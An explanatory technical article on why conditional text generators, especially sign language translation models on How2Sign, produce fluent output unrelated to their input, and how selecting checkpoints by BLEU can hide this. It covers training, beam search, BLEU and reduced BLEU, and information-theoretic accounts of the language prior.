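# Fluent output unrelated to the input: why conditional text generators produce it, and how checkpoint selection by overlap scores can hide it

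## How conditional text generators are trained, scored and selected

A conditional text generator is a model that produces text, such as a translation, transcript or description, from an input. The input may be a sentence in another language, a recording of speech, a photograph, a video of a person signing or a measurement of brain activity. Researchers train a neural network on pairs of inputs and matching texts that people wrote or spoke. The trained model can produce sentences that are grammatical and typical of their subject, yet have little or nothing to do with the input. *Sign Language Translation from Instructional Videos* (Tarrés, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) warns that a model translating American Sign Language may produce realistic English that is completely unrelated to the video. Both this failure and the difficulty of noticing it start with the usual ways of training, scoring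 and selecting models.

### Encoder and decoder

Most of these models have two parts. The encoder converts the input into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and the decoder converts the vectors into text, one word at a time. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) used this arrangement to translate English into French in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*. Their encoder and decoder were both recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time and carry a running state forward. The decoder started from the encoder's state at the end of the English sentence, which consisted of 8,000 numbers. A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Sutskever and colleagues described their decoder as essentially a language model whose predictions also depend on the input sentence.

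A fixed-length vector can hold only limited information about a long sentence. The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, keeps a separate vector for every input position and lets the decoder use all of them through attention. At each step, the decoder computes a query vector and takes its dot product with a key vector for each input position. The softmax function turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and the decoder uses them to compute a weighted sum of the input's value vectors. Another attention step in the same decoder layer does this over the words the decoder has already produced.

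The decoder has two sources of information for each new word, the text so far and the input. In Vaswani and colleagues' design, each layer adds the result of an attention step to its existing vector, so the input contributes one term in a sum. If that term carries nothing useful, the other terms can still be enough for a fluent continuation.

The same design also works for inputs other than text. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues captioned photographs by converting each picture into a single vector and feeding it to the decoder as if it were the caption's first word. Tarrés and colleagues passed sign language videos through a network built to recognise human actions, then fed the resulting vectors to a Transformer with six encoder and three decoder layers.

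### Probabilities for the next word

Write x for the input and y for the output text, with words y₁, y₂ and so on up to a marker that ends the sentence. The model assigns a probability to the whole text by multiplying one probability per word:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) · …

Each factor is the probability of the next word given the input and all the words before it. This factorisation is exact by the chain rule of probability. At every position, the decoder computes a score for each item in its vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Many systems use pieces of words, known as tokens, instead of whole words, which leaves the formula otherwise unchanged. Tarrés and colleagues used a vocabulary of 7,000 tokens.

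The input matters more for some words than for others. For example, a video's English text might be "in this clip i'm going to show you how to tie a bowline". After "in this clip i'm going", the next word is almost certainly "to", whatever the video shows. After "show you how to", hundreds of verbs are possible, and only the video shows which one is right. A model's language prior is its prediction of the text before it takes the input into account. A stock phrase is a word sequence so frequent in the training texts that a model can predict it without the input. Tarrés and colleagues name "In this clip I'm going to show you how to" as one of the frequent patterns in their instructional videos. This phrase makes up ten of the thirteen words in the bowline sentence.

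Recent systems often start with a strong language prior. *Grounding or Guessing?* (Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that sign language translation systems increasingly rely on large language models to produce their text. According to the paper, this has largely solved the problem of fluency but made the systems depend more on the prior.

### Training with the correct words supplied

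Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the human-written texts more probable. The loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct word, and the average of these losses is the cross-entropy. The loss is 0.01 when the correct word has probability 0.99, 0.69 when it has probability 0.5, and 3.91 when it has probability 0.02. Sutskever and colleagues expressed the same objective as maximising the average log probability of the correct translation, over 12 million sentence pairs.

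During training, the model predicts each word from the correct words before it, rather than from its own earlier predictions. To predict the eleventh word of the bowline sentence, it receives the ten correct words before it, even if it predicted the tenth wrongly. This is called teacher forcing, and *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) cites Williams and Zipser (1989) for the method. It makes training stable and quick because the model can learn from every position in a sentence from the start. It also means that a plain language model could do part of the task at every position, using only the preceding words. Bengio and colleagues remark that supplying the previous correct word helps the model learn "a kind of language model" over the output words. The loss does not distinguish correct predictions based on the input from those based on the preceding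 text, which is one reason why a model can come to neglect the input.

In use, there are no correct words to supply, so the decoder continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias. If a model writes "show you how to make" where the signer meant "tie", then "a salad" becomes a more natural continuation than "a bowline". Bengio and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch with scheduled sampling, which randomly gives the model either the correct previous word or one of its own at each position in a training text. The model's own words are used more often as training proceeds. On a collection of photographs with five human captions each, this raised the BLEU score (a measure of shared wording, explained below) from 28.8 to 30.6. A model trained entirely without teacher forcing, always continuing from its own words, reached only 11.2.

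The harm done by exposure bias is less settled than the term's frequent use suggests. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) describes teacher forcing as the cause, "if any", and exposure bias as the symptom. It argues that complaints about exposure bias amount to complaints about poor generalisation, judged by a standard that differs from the one used in training and usually goes unstated.

### Searching for a probable sentence

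A trained model gives probabilities, and a further procedure turns them into a sentence. The simplest is greedy search, which takes the most probable word at each step and stops at the end marker. It can miss a better sentence whose first word was slightly less probable. Checking every possible sentence would avoid that, but the number of candidates grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the sentence length, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. A vocabulary of 7,000 tokens and a length of thirteen give about 10⁵⁰ candidates.

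Beam search is the usual compromise. In the version that Sutskever and colleagues describe, the program keeps a small number B of partial sentences. It extends each of them with every word in the vocabulary and keeps only the B most probable results. When a sentence receives its end marker, the program moves it to a list of finished candidates, and at the end it chooses the most probable one. Small beams are enough, since an ensemble of five models obtained a BLEU score of 33.00 with a beam of one, which is greedy search, 34.50 with a beam of two and 34.81 with a beam of twelve. Tarrés and colleagues used a beam of five. Each added word lowers the probability of the whole sentence, so an uncorrected search favours short sentences, and many systems correct for length. The system in *Stack Attention* (2023), a paper on a modified Transformer, divides the log probability by the number of tokens.

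Beam search looks for a sentence to which the model assigns high probability given the input. It does not separately check the sentence against the video or recording. If the input has barely changed the probabilities, the search will return a sentence that is probable under the language prior alone, and that sentence will usually be fluent.

### Ungrounded output

Ungrounded output, which many papers call hallucination, is text or part of a text that the input does not support, however fluent it is. Hamidullah and colleagues define hallucination in sign language translation as the generation of content words (strictly, tokens) that the signed video does not support. If the signer explains how to tie a bowline and the model produces "in this clip i'm going to show you how to make a salad", the words "make a salad" are ungrounded. The video does support the opening words, because the signer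 did say that, but the model may have guessed them without using the video. The input can therefore support a word even when the model did not rely on the input to produce it.

An ordinary mistranslation differs from ungrounded output because it still depends on the source. The German word "Bank" means both a bench and a financial institution, and a system that translates "Er sitzt auf der Bank" as a man sitting on a financial institution has processed the source sentence but chosen the wrong meaning. Changing "Bank" to "Stuhl" will change the output to "chair". Ungrounded output depends on the source weakly or not at all, so a quite different input might have led to the same sentence. One test of this dependence, the input control, is to replace the true input with noise, a blank or another example's input and score the output again.

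Hamidullah and colleagues hold that hallucinations in sign language translation are "directly equivalent to translation errors", because the video is the source language itself rather than an illustration beside it. That is fair for a deaf person who depends on the translation, since a wrong sentence is wrong whatever produced it. But the difference matters to a researcher who wants to repair the system, because a model that confuses two similar signs needs better recognition, whereas a model that ignores the signing may gain nothing from it. The two can be hard to tell apart from a single output, since "How to tie a necktie" might come from a misread sign or from a guess. In *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation*, Yazdani, Hamidullah and colleagues (2025) had a large language model compare each output with the human translation and sort the outputs by the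 severity of their hallucinations. This comparison can establish how far an output strays from the human translation, but not why it does.

The word hallucination is also commonly used for false statements by chatbots, which are judged against facts about the world. Yazdani and colleagues cite a broad definition by Ji and colleagues (2023) that covers both content that diverges from the source and content inconsistent with known facts. A conditional generator's output is judged against its input. If a signer claims that sailors invented the bowline in 1950, a translation that repeats this false claim is grounded. If the model adds that Paris is the capital of France, the addition is true but ungrounded, because the signer didn't say it.

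### BLEU and other overlap scores

To measure quality without human judges for every experiment, researchers compare the output with a human-written text, the reference. An overlap score counts the words or word sequences that the two share. The most widely used overlap score in translation is BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002. Some papers call it BLEU-4, which Tarrés and colleagues point out is the same score.

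BLEU starts from four precisions. The precision p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference; p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding shares for sequences of two, three and four words. The counts are clipped, which means that a sequence earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output consisting of "to to to to" would have a perfect p₁ against the bowline sentence; with it, only two of the four words count. The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions multiplied by a brevity penalty, BP:

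BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could achieve high precision by producing only the few words most likely to be correct. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

For example, the reference might be "in this clip i'm going to show you how to tie a bowline", which has thirteen words. The two outputs to compare are candidate A, "in this clip i'm going to show you how to make a salad", and candidate B, "today you will learn to tie a bowline".

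| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 11/13 | 9/12 | 8/11 | 7/10 | 1 | about 75 |
| Candidate B | 5/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 1/5 | about 0.535 | about 20 |

Candidate A has the wrong subject, but it shares the ten-word stock phrase and the word "a" with the reference. Every matching sequence of two or more words comes from that phrase. Candidate B conveys what the viewer will learn, but it uses different words, and only eight instead of thirteen. The brevity penalty explains only part of the gap. Without it, candidate B would score about 37, still less than half of candidate A's score.

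The example shows a tendency but is not enough to judge BLEU, which was designed to score whole corpora. To score a corpus, the program adds up the matches and the totals over all sentences before dividing one by the other, and it compares total lengths. Scores for single sentences are erratic. "Learn to tie the bowline" shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its p₃ and its score are both zero unless the software substitutes a small value. Such accidents average out over thousands of sentences, but the effect of a stock phrase does not if the phrase recurs in both the outputs and the references.

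The penalty on different wording does appear across a whole corpus. Yazdani and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the outputs of four sign language translation systems on a test set of German weather forecasts. For the strongest system, TwoStream-SLT, BLEU fell from 28.2 to 12.7. BLEURT, which a neural network computes from meaning as well as wording, rose slightly, from 0.597 to 0.604. No human judges checked the results, so changes in meaning may explain some of the fall in BLEU, but the steady BLEURT score makes it unlikely that they explain most of it.

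BLEU scores also depend on the program that computes them. Sutskever and colleagues scored a rival system's translations at 37.0 with their own procedure, while the official results page listed 35.8. A one-point difference between papers therefore means little unless both used the same scoring procedure.

ROUGE and CIDEr are also common overlap scores. ROUGE mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's word sequences that appear in the output. CIDEr, which researchers use mostly for image captions, compares an output with several references and gives less weight to sequences that are frequent across the whole collection.

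All of these scores take two texts and return a number. Yazdani and colleagues stress that, for sign language, the calculation does not use the video.

### Choosing a checkpoint

A model's parameters change throughout training, and the last version is not always the best. A model that trains too long on a small dataset begins to memorise it and does worse on new material. Researchers therefore save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and choose among them.

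1. The researchers divide their pairs into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. They train on the training set and save a checkpoint at regular intervals.
3. For each checkpoint, they run beam search on the inputs of the validation set and compute an overlap score, usually BLEU, against the references.
4. They keep the checkpoint with the highest score and discard the others. Some stop the training early once the score has ceased to improve.
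5. They run the surviving checkpoint on the test set and publish its score as the result for the model.

Tarrés and colleagues trained for 108 epochs (passes through the training set) and validated every two epochs. This gave them about 54 versions of the model's parameters to choose from, and the published figures come from one of them.

BLEU is a common criterion for selecting checkpoints, but not the only one. *Stack Attention* describes selection by cross-entropy. Training takes a checkpoint after every 50,000 examples, halves the learning rate after two checkpoints without improvement, and stops after four. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is then selected. This method takes less compute because it requires no search, but it gives the model the correct preceding words during evaluation. Vaswani and colleagues averaged the parameters of several checkpoints instead of selecting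 one. They used the last five, saved ten minutes apart, for their smaller models and the last twenty for the larger ones.

The selection criterion can change which checkpoint is chosen, because loss and overlap scores do not always improve together. Vaswani and colleagues found that label smoothing, which keeps a model from becoming too certain of any one word, worsened perplexity from 4.67 to 4.92 but improved BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8. Perplexity is derived from the cross-entropy, and lower is better. Bengio and colleagues saw the reverse with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training: the log likelihood of the captions improved while BLEU fell from 28.8 to 28.1. The differences are small, and the comparisons are between separately trained models rather than checkpoints of one run, but they show that the two kinds of measure can rank models differently.

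When checkpoints are selected by BLEU, one can get the highest score by translating more of the input correctly or by reproducing the stock phrases of the references more exactly. Tarrés and colleagues concluded that this common practice "may be misleading" and selected their own checkpoints by reduced BLEU, which removes frequent words that carry little meaning before computing the score.

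## Sign language translation on How2Sign: the warning about choosing checkpoints by BLEU

The warning comes from work on How2Sign, a dataset of almost 80 hours of instructional videos in American Sign Language, with an English text for each signed sentence. The videos cover ten topics, and the training texts contain about 15,600 different words. Most earlier research had used PHOENIX-2014T, a dataset of German weather forecasts with nine hours of training video and fewer than 3,000 different words. Many systems built for PHOENIX-2014T learned from glosses, written labels for single signs. How2Sign had no published glosses in 2023, so a model had to learn from the videos and English sentences alone.

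### The 2023 baseline and later scores

Tarrés and colleagues published the first translation results for How2Sign. They used a network called I3D to convert 16 consecutive video frames at a time into a vector of 1,024 numbers. I3D was trained on photographs, then on videos of everyday actions, and finally on sign language videos. They trained a Transformer on these vectors for 108 epochs, which took 3.5 hours on a single graphics card. The model scored 8.03 BLEU and 2.21 reduced BLEU on the test set, and 8.89 and 2.79 on the validation set.

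Later systems have scored much higher. Hamidullah, van Genabith and España-Bonet (2025), in *Sign Language Translation with Sentence Embedding Supervision*, reached a BLEU of 11.7 with How2Sign as their only sign language data, and 12.0 when they also trained on the German weather forecasts. They trained the encoder to predict a vector that represents the meaning of the English sentence. *VTaMo* (2026) gives 18.47 for a system that aligns the video with the text at several levels of detail. The highest score appears to be the 23.1 that Thomas, Fish and Bowden (2025) reported in *SignBind-LLM*. General-purpose models scored far lower without special training. In *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.41 and GPT-5 scored 0.10.

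The ranking of the specialised systems is uncertain. *Think in Latent Thoughts* (2026) claims the best gloss-free result on How2Sign with 13.39, but the comparison in *VTaMo* includes two other systems at 14.9 and 16.2. *MoGloss* (Hong and Košecká, 2026) attributes such difficulties in comparing systems to differences in video features, pretraining data and test splits. *Gloss-Free Sign Language Translation* (2026) describes an attempt to remove these differences by rebuilding the main systems in one codebase. Many of the published gains then shrank.

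A higher BLEU score also doesn't show which part of a system has improved. Thomas and colleagues' system first converts the video into a sequence of gloss-like words, which a separately trained language model then turns into English. With a language model of 250 million parameters, the system scored 16.5, one point above the previous best. A larger language model added another 6.6 points. The larger model may have expressed the recognised signs in better English, or been better at guessing what the signer was likely to say.

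A BLEU score of 100 is not a realistic ceiling either. When Hamidullah and colleagues gave their text decoder the meaning vector of the correct English sentence instead of a video, the best score was only 23.3.

### Six translations from the 2023 model

Tarrés and colleagues printed six outputs of their best model beside the references, with both scores for each. The table shortens or paraphrases the longer sentences.

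| | Reference | Output | BLEU | Reduced BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a great vital point technique for women's self defense" | "a great point for women's self defense" | 38.25 | 30.29 |
| 2 | "In this clip I'm going to show you how to tape your cables down." | "In this clip I'm going to show you how to improve push ups." | 64.53 | 24.88 |
| 3 | how to load a still to distil lavender oil | how to "fold the ink for the lid of the oil" | 29.82 | 6.77 |
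| 4 | a dancer needs a veil and should grab it as far out as possible | a belly dancer needs to "grab the thumb, and try to avoid it" | 8.04 | 4.93 |
| 5 | two ways to set up a low-impact campfire | not wanting to take off a spray skirt | 3.79 | 0.85 |
| 6 | "So, this is a very important part of the process." | "It's a very important part of the process." | 61.86 | 0 |

Example 2 has the highest BLEU score of the six, although it describes push-ups instead of securing cables. Like candidate A in the bowline example, it reproduces the ten-word stock phrase and gets the subject wrong. Example 1 loses the "vital point technique" but preserves most of the meaning, and it scores 26 points lower. Even the correct translation in Example 6 scores slightly lower than Example 2.

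In Example 3, the shared phrase is "we're going to talk about how to". The rest of the sentence has little to do with distillation, apart from the word "oil", which may come from the video or from luck. Example 4 has a low BLEU score despite some agreement with the reference. Both mention dancing, needing and grabbing, and belly dancing suits the veil. The model probably took something from the video, yet the score is an eighth of Example 2's. In Example 5, the model turned instructions for a campfire into a rambling sentence about a piece of kayaking equipment, and both scores are low.

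These examples show that a stock phrase can give a wrong translation a high score. Tarrés and colleagues don't report how many outputs have a correct stock phrase and a wrong subject, so it's unclear how often this happens.

### How reduced BLEU works

Reduced BLEU, or rBLEU, is BLEU computed after deleting a fixed list of words from both the output and the reference. The idea came from Microsoft's entry in a 2022 competition on Swiss German Sign Language, described in *Clean Text and Full-Body Transformer* (Dey, Pal and colleagues, 2022). The team noticed that the models with the highest BLEU scores produced the most stop words, which are frequent words with little meaning of their own, so they deleted German stop words such as "der", "oder" and "wird" before computing the score.

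Tarrés and colleagues built their English word list from the most frequent words in the How2Sign training texts, removing meaningful words by hand. The list has 145 entries, mostly articles, prepositions, pronouns and auxiliary verbs. It also includes "going", "how" and "make", but not "clip" or "show".

After the deletions, "in this clip i'm going to show you how to tie a bowline" becomes "clip show tie bowline". The next table shows the results of the same procedure for the two candidates from the bowline example and for a variant of candidate A that ends in "bake a cake".

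| | Remaining words | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A ("make a salad") | clip show salad | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0/1 | no sequence |
| Candidate B | today learn tie bowline | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |
| Variant of A ("bake a cake") | clip show bake cake | 2/4 | 1/3 | 0/2 | 0/1 |

Candidates A and B both score zero because neither shares a three-word sequence with the shortened reference. The deletions have removed candidate A's large advantage under ordinary BLEU, but they have not put the better translation ahead. With smoothing, which replaces zero counts with small values, candidate B and the sentence about baking a cake would receive the same positive score, because matching "clip show" counts as much as matching "tie bowline".

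The same remnant explains an odd figure in the six examples. The reduced BLEU of Example 2 is 24.88, the second highest of the six and not far below that of the good translation in Example 1, yet Tarrés and colleagues describe it as low. Its shortened output and reference share only the words "clip" and "show". Without smoothing, all six examples would score zero, because no shortened output shares a four-word sequence with its reference. The reduced scores for single sentences therefore depend heavily on the smoothing method.

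Reduced BLEU also has a problem with short sentences, because a sentence needs at least four words to contain a four-word sequence. After the deletions, 40% of the test sentences had fewer than three words. In Example 6, only "important part process" remains on both sides, so the match is perfect but the score is zero. Tarrés and colleagues reply that short sentences are easier to translate, so the score identifies models that translate difficult ones better. They also write that only longer sentences contribute to reduced BLEU. In a corpus-level score, this is true of p₄ but not of p₁, because even a single remaining word contributes to p₁.

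Some of the deleted words matter in an instructional video. The list contains "not", "don't", "doesn't" and "can't", so "don't cut the rope" and "cut the rope" both become "cut rope". It also contains "up" and "down", which makes "turn it up" and "turn it down" identical. The German list that Dey and colleagues published does not include "nicht" ("not").

The fall from 8.03 to 2.21 does not measure how much of the BLEU score came from guessing, because deleting function words leaves only content words, which are harder to match even for a model that uses the video. A correct translation that says "fasten" where the reference has "tie" loses more under reduced BLEU than under BLEU, because fewer other words remain to match.

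### The model that ignored its input

Tarrés and colleagues also tried using poses as input instead of I3D vectors. Poses are the coordinates of points on the signer's body, which a program called MediaPipe extracts from each frame. The resulting model scored only 0.8 BLEU on the test set. When they read its outputs, they found that the decoder was "discarding the conditioning provided by the encoder" and working only as a language model, so its output was completely ungrounded.

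Their tentative explanation was that they had given the model each pose as a flat list of coordinates, which hides how the parts of the body are connected. Later results count against this as the main cause. Hong and Košecká also represent each frame as a flat list, of 207 numbers, and their model translates How2Sign better than their reproductions of three recent methods. They first trained their encoder on hundreds of hours of signing, partly by having it fill in missing gloss-like words that a language model had derived from the captions. On one version of their data, the encoder recovered 19% of the missing words, but only 1% when they replaced the signer's movements with those from another video. The encoder was clearly using the poses, so a flat list can carry enough information.

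The amount of training data is a more likely explanation. *VTaMo* lists a pose-based model from the YouTube-ASL project at a BLEU of 1.22 on How2Sign, close to the score of the failed 2023 run. Hamidullah and colleagues give 12.4 for the same project's model after pretraining on YouTube-ASL, a dataset about ten times the size of How2Sign. With little data, a decoder may learn to predict English long before the encoder learns to extract anything useful from the poses.

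BLEU did expose this complete failure. The pose model scored a tenth as high as the I3D model, so anyone choosing between the two by BLEU would have picked the right one. The result also gives a rough estimate of the no-input score on How2Sign, the score a model can reach when its input carries no information about the reference. If fluent guessing scores about 0.8, most of the I3D model's 8.03 must have come from the video. A language model may need the video even to use a stock phrase in the right place, since only some sentences in an instructional video introduce its subject.

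This estimate comes from a single exploratory run, and a model better at guessing might have scored higher. An input control for the I3D model, such as scoring it again with another sentence's video, would have given a firmer figure, but Tarrés and colleagues report none. Still, on this dataset, BLEU can separate a model that ignores the video from one that uses it. The run therefore narrows their warning to checkpoints that all use the video to some extent and differ by a few tenths of a point.

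### Whether reduced BLEU selects better checkpoints

The only direct evidence comes from the Microsoft entry. Dey and colleagues compared the model they submitted with an earlier checkpoint on 420 validation sentences.

| | BLEU | Reduced BLEU | Stop words produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.91 | 0.66 | 2,237 |
| Submitted model | 0.77 | 0.78 | 2,125 |

Selecting by BLEU would have picked the earlier checkpoint, which Dey and colleagues call "clearly worse". The model they submitted scored higher on reduced BLEU and came first in the competition in both the automatic and the human evaluation. But the human judges compared it with other teams' systems, not with the earlier checkpoint, so the judgement that the earlier checkpoint was worse is the developers' own, based on reading the outputs. At scores below one, a few matching word sequences can reverse the order. Dey and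 colleagues say it is unclear how much small BLEU differences mean to a human reader. In a further experiment, BLEU and reduced BLEU ranked four systems in the same order.

Tarrés and colleagues describe their work as an empirical test of whether reduced BLEU leads to better checkpoints. Neither the main text nor the appendix includes the comparison that would settle the question, in which people who know American Sign Language would judge translations from two checkpoints of the same training run, the one with the highest BLEU and the one with the highest reduced BLEU. They give reduced BLEU for about twenty configurations of the model without the BLEU scores, and their six examples all come from one model. Where they do give both scores, the two agree, with the optimised settings scoring 3.47 points higher than the defaults on BLEU and 1.8 points higher on reduced BLEU. They also mention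 a consistent correlation between reduced BLEU and how well the model captures meaning, but they don't say how they measured it.

The missing comparison would be quick to run, since training takes 3.5 hours. *Replication Data for: Sign language translation for instructional videos*, released by the same team (listed there as Tarres Benet, Gállego Olsina and colleagues), contains the video features, model weights, labels and word list.

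Roy, Thumu and colleagues (2024), in *American Sign Language Video to Text Translation*, came closest to an independent test. They trained the 2023 model again from scratch and obtained a test BLEU of 7.94 and a reduced BLEU of 2.43, so the baseline can be reproduced. They then tried 18 further configurations. The one with the highest reduced BLEU on the validation set was not the one they list with the highest BLEU:

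| | Validation BLEU | Validation reduced BLEU | Test BLEU | Test reduced BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best by reduced BLEU | 9.39 | 3.29 | 7.95 | 2.56 |
| Best by BLEU | 9.59 | 2.92 | 8.46 | 2.45 |

The choice of score therefore changed which model won, but it did not show which model was better, because each winner came out ahead on the score used to select it and no human judged the translations. The differences are also small. The two winners differ by 0.11 in reduced BLEU on the test set, less than the 0.22 between the original training run and Roy and colleagues' repetition of it with nominally the same model. The 0.51 gap in BLEU is about the same as the half-point margin of error that Hamidullah and colleagues calculated for their own BLEU scores on this test set. The winners are also separately trained configurations, so the result is only indirect evidence about choosing among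 checkpoints of one run.

Few other researchers have adopted reduced BLEU. *Continuous Bangla Sign Language Translation* (2025) describes using it with lists of the 100 most frequent words for German, 290 for English and 300 for Bengali. The English list is twice as long as the 2023 one, and a longer list changes the score even if the translations stay the same. Reduced BLEU scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the researchers deleted the same words.

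Most recent work on How2Sign relies on standard scores. Hamidullah and colleagues use BLEU, BLEURT and chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* lists BLEU, ROUGE-L and BLEURT as its measures. Hong and Košecká report only BLEU, but in their main comparison they train every system on How2Sign for 20 epochs and report the last checkpoint rather than choosing one by score.

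## Why training on paired data can teach the language and not the input

A model can learn most of what its training rewards without using the input. Information theory gives this share exactly, and experiments on text-only models, translation systems and autoencoders help explain why some models learn only that much.

### How much of the loss depends on the input

The training loss for a whole text is the sum of the losses for its words, which equals −log p for the text. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits, and one bit is 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units used so far.

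Suppose a model gives each text y a probability q(y) that doesn't depend on the input x. If p(y) is the true frequency of the text, the model's expected loss is

−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = H(Y) + D(p‖q)

Here H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) is the entropy of the texts, which measures how unpredictable they are. D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)] is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the true frequencies p. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The best model that ignores the input therefore reproduces the true frequencies of the texts, and its expected loss is H(Y).

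A model that uses the input can give the texts different probabilities for each x. The same argument, applied to one input at a time, shows that the lowest possible loss for that input is the entropy of the texts that can accompany it. The average over all inputs is the conditional entropy H(Y|X). The two best models differ by

H(Y) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y)

The mutual information I(X;Y) is the average amount by which the input X reduces uncertainty about the text Y. Once a model has learned the language perfectly, using the input can lower its loss by at most I(X;Y).

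A small artificial corpus shows how the parts can compare. Tarrés and colleagues give an average length of eleven words for How2Sign sentences, so let every text have eleven words, from a vocabulary of 1,024. Each text consists of one of four equally frequent ten-word openings and one of 64 equally frequent topic words. The four openings have no words in common, and any opening can precede any topic. An untrained model gives every word a probability of 1/1,024, a loss of 10 bits per word. If the video fully determines the text, the losses are:

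| | First word | Words 2 to 10 | Topic word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10 bits | 90 bits | 10 bits | 110 bits |
| Best model without the input | 2 bits | 0 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits |
| Best model with the input | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A model that never uses the video can remove 102 of the 110 bits of loss, or 93%. Its average loss per word falls from 6.93 to 0.50 in natural-logarithm units, which would look like success on a training curve. At most the remaining 8 bits depend on the video. If the signing establishes the topic but the English translator chose freely among the four openings, no model can predict that choice, and the mutual information is only 6 bits.

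Teacher forcing makes the reward for using the input vary greatly across a sentence. The mutual information is a sum over positions, and each term is the information the input adds about the word at that position, given the correct words before it. In the artificial corpus, nine of the eleven terms are zero because the first word determines the next nine.

BLEU weights the opening and the topic quite differently from the loss. A model that produces the same sentence for every video would score about 22 on this corpus. If it learned to identify the opening from the video but still guessed the topic, it would score about 89. The 2 bits that determine the opening therefore add 67 BLEU points, while the 6 bits that determine the topic add 11.

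Real sentences are far less regular than these, so the 93% is not an estimate for any actual dataset. In every dataset, though, a model can learn some things from the texts alone and needs the input to learn others. Early in training, the gradients usually favour what it can learn from the texts alone.

### Why frequent patterns come first

The gradient of the loss (in natural-log units) with respect to the decoder's score for a word is q − 1 if the word is correct and q otherwise, where q is the probability the model gave it. Many decoders also add a bias to each word's score, which is the same in every context. Averaged over the training data, the gradient of this bias is the word's average predicted probability minus its actual frequency. If "to" makes up a tenth of all words and an untrained model gives it a probability of 0.001, the average gradient is about −0.1. Every batch of examples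 pushes the bias up, whatever the videos contain.

A weight that connects a feature of the video to a word receives a less consistent signal. Its gradient is the error in the word's probability multiplied by the value of the feature. If the feature is only loosely related to the word, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and what remains may be smaller than the random variation between batches. Topic words are also rare. In 6,400 sentences from the artificial corpus, each topic word occurs only 100 times, while each opening occurs 1,600 times. To learn the sign for one topic, the model would have to find what those 100 videos have in common despite differences in signer, speed and camera angle. The encoder's parameters are also changing, so the decoder has to learn from features whose meaning is not yet stable.

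*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports that language models trained only on text first predict words by their overall frequency, then by the frequency of word pairs, and only later make more nuanced predictions. At the very beginning of training, such models often repeat a single word such as "the", according to *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021).

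The pattern holds for quite different networks. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints of Transformers and two newer designs, Mamba and RWKV, with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They tested the models on sentences that none had seen in training, and compared each model's word probabilities with the frequencies of word sequences in its training data. The probabilities correlated most strongly with the frequencies of single words at first, then of pairs, then of progressively longer sequences up to five words, the longest tested. As the correlation with longer sequences rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell. Among eighteen models trained on the same text, six of each design, the correlation between any two was at least 0.93 from the 80th training step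 onwards. These models receive only the preceding text, so the results concern how a decoder learns language, not how it learns to use a video.

### When translation models begin to use the source

Translation models go through the same phase before they begin to translate. In *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2021) examined outputs from successive points in the training of systems that learned from 2.5 million English–Russian and 5.8 million English–German sentence pairs. During the first 500 training steps, every word the English–Russian Transformer produced was among the ten most frequent in its vocabulary. It then used the fifty most frequent, and rarer words appeared only later. Between steps 1,000 and 2,000, its outputs contained very common word pairs, but longer stretches were not necessarily fluent.

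Voita (2021), in *NMT Training through the Lens of SMT*, follows how a model's German translation of one sentence, "six months of construction works, that's brutal", changes during training. The model first repeats the most frequent word, then a frequent pair, then a three-word sequence, and then combines frequent phrases. Words related to the English sentence appear next, and a reasonable translation comes last. Voita and colleagues found the same order in an older recurrent network and in a Transformer without a separate encoder, which treats the source and its translation as one continuous text.

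An earlier paper by the same team, *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020), measured how much the source influences each prediction. It used layerwise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the model's most probable next word and works backwards through the network. At each layer, the method divides the score among the units that contributed to it, keeping the total constant. At the input words, the whole score is split between the source sentence and the prefix, the part of the translation that precedes the predicted word, so the two shares sum to one.

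In a model trained on a million English–French pairs, the source's share fell at the start of training, then rose, and finally changed little. The outputs consisted of frequent phrases while the share fell, and translation quality improved rapidly while it rose. It is therefore normal for a decoder to rely on its own text for a while during training, but in the pose-based How2Sign run the decoder apparently never stopped doing so.

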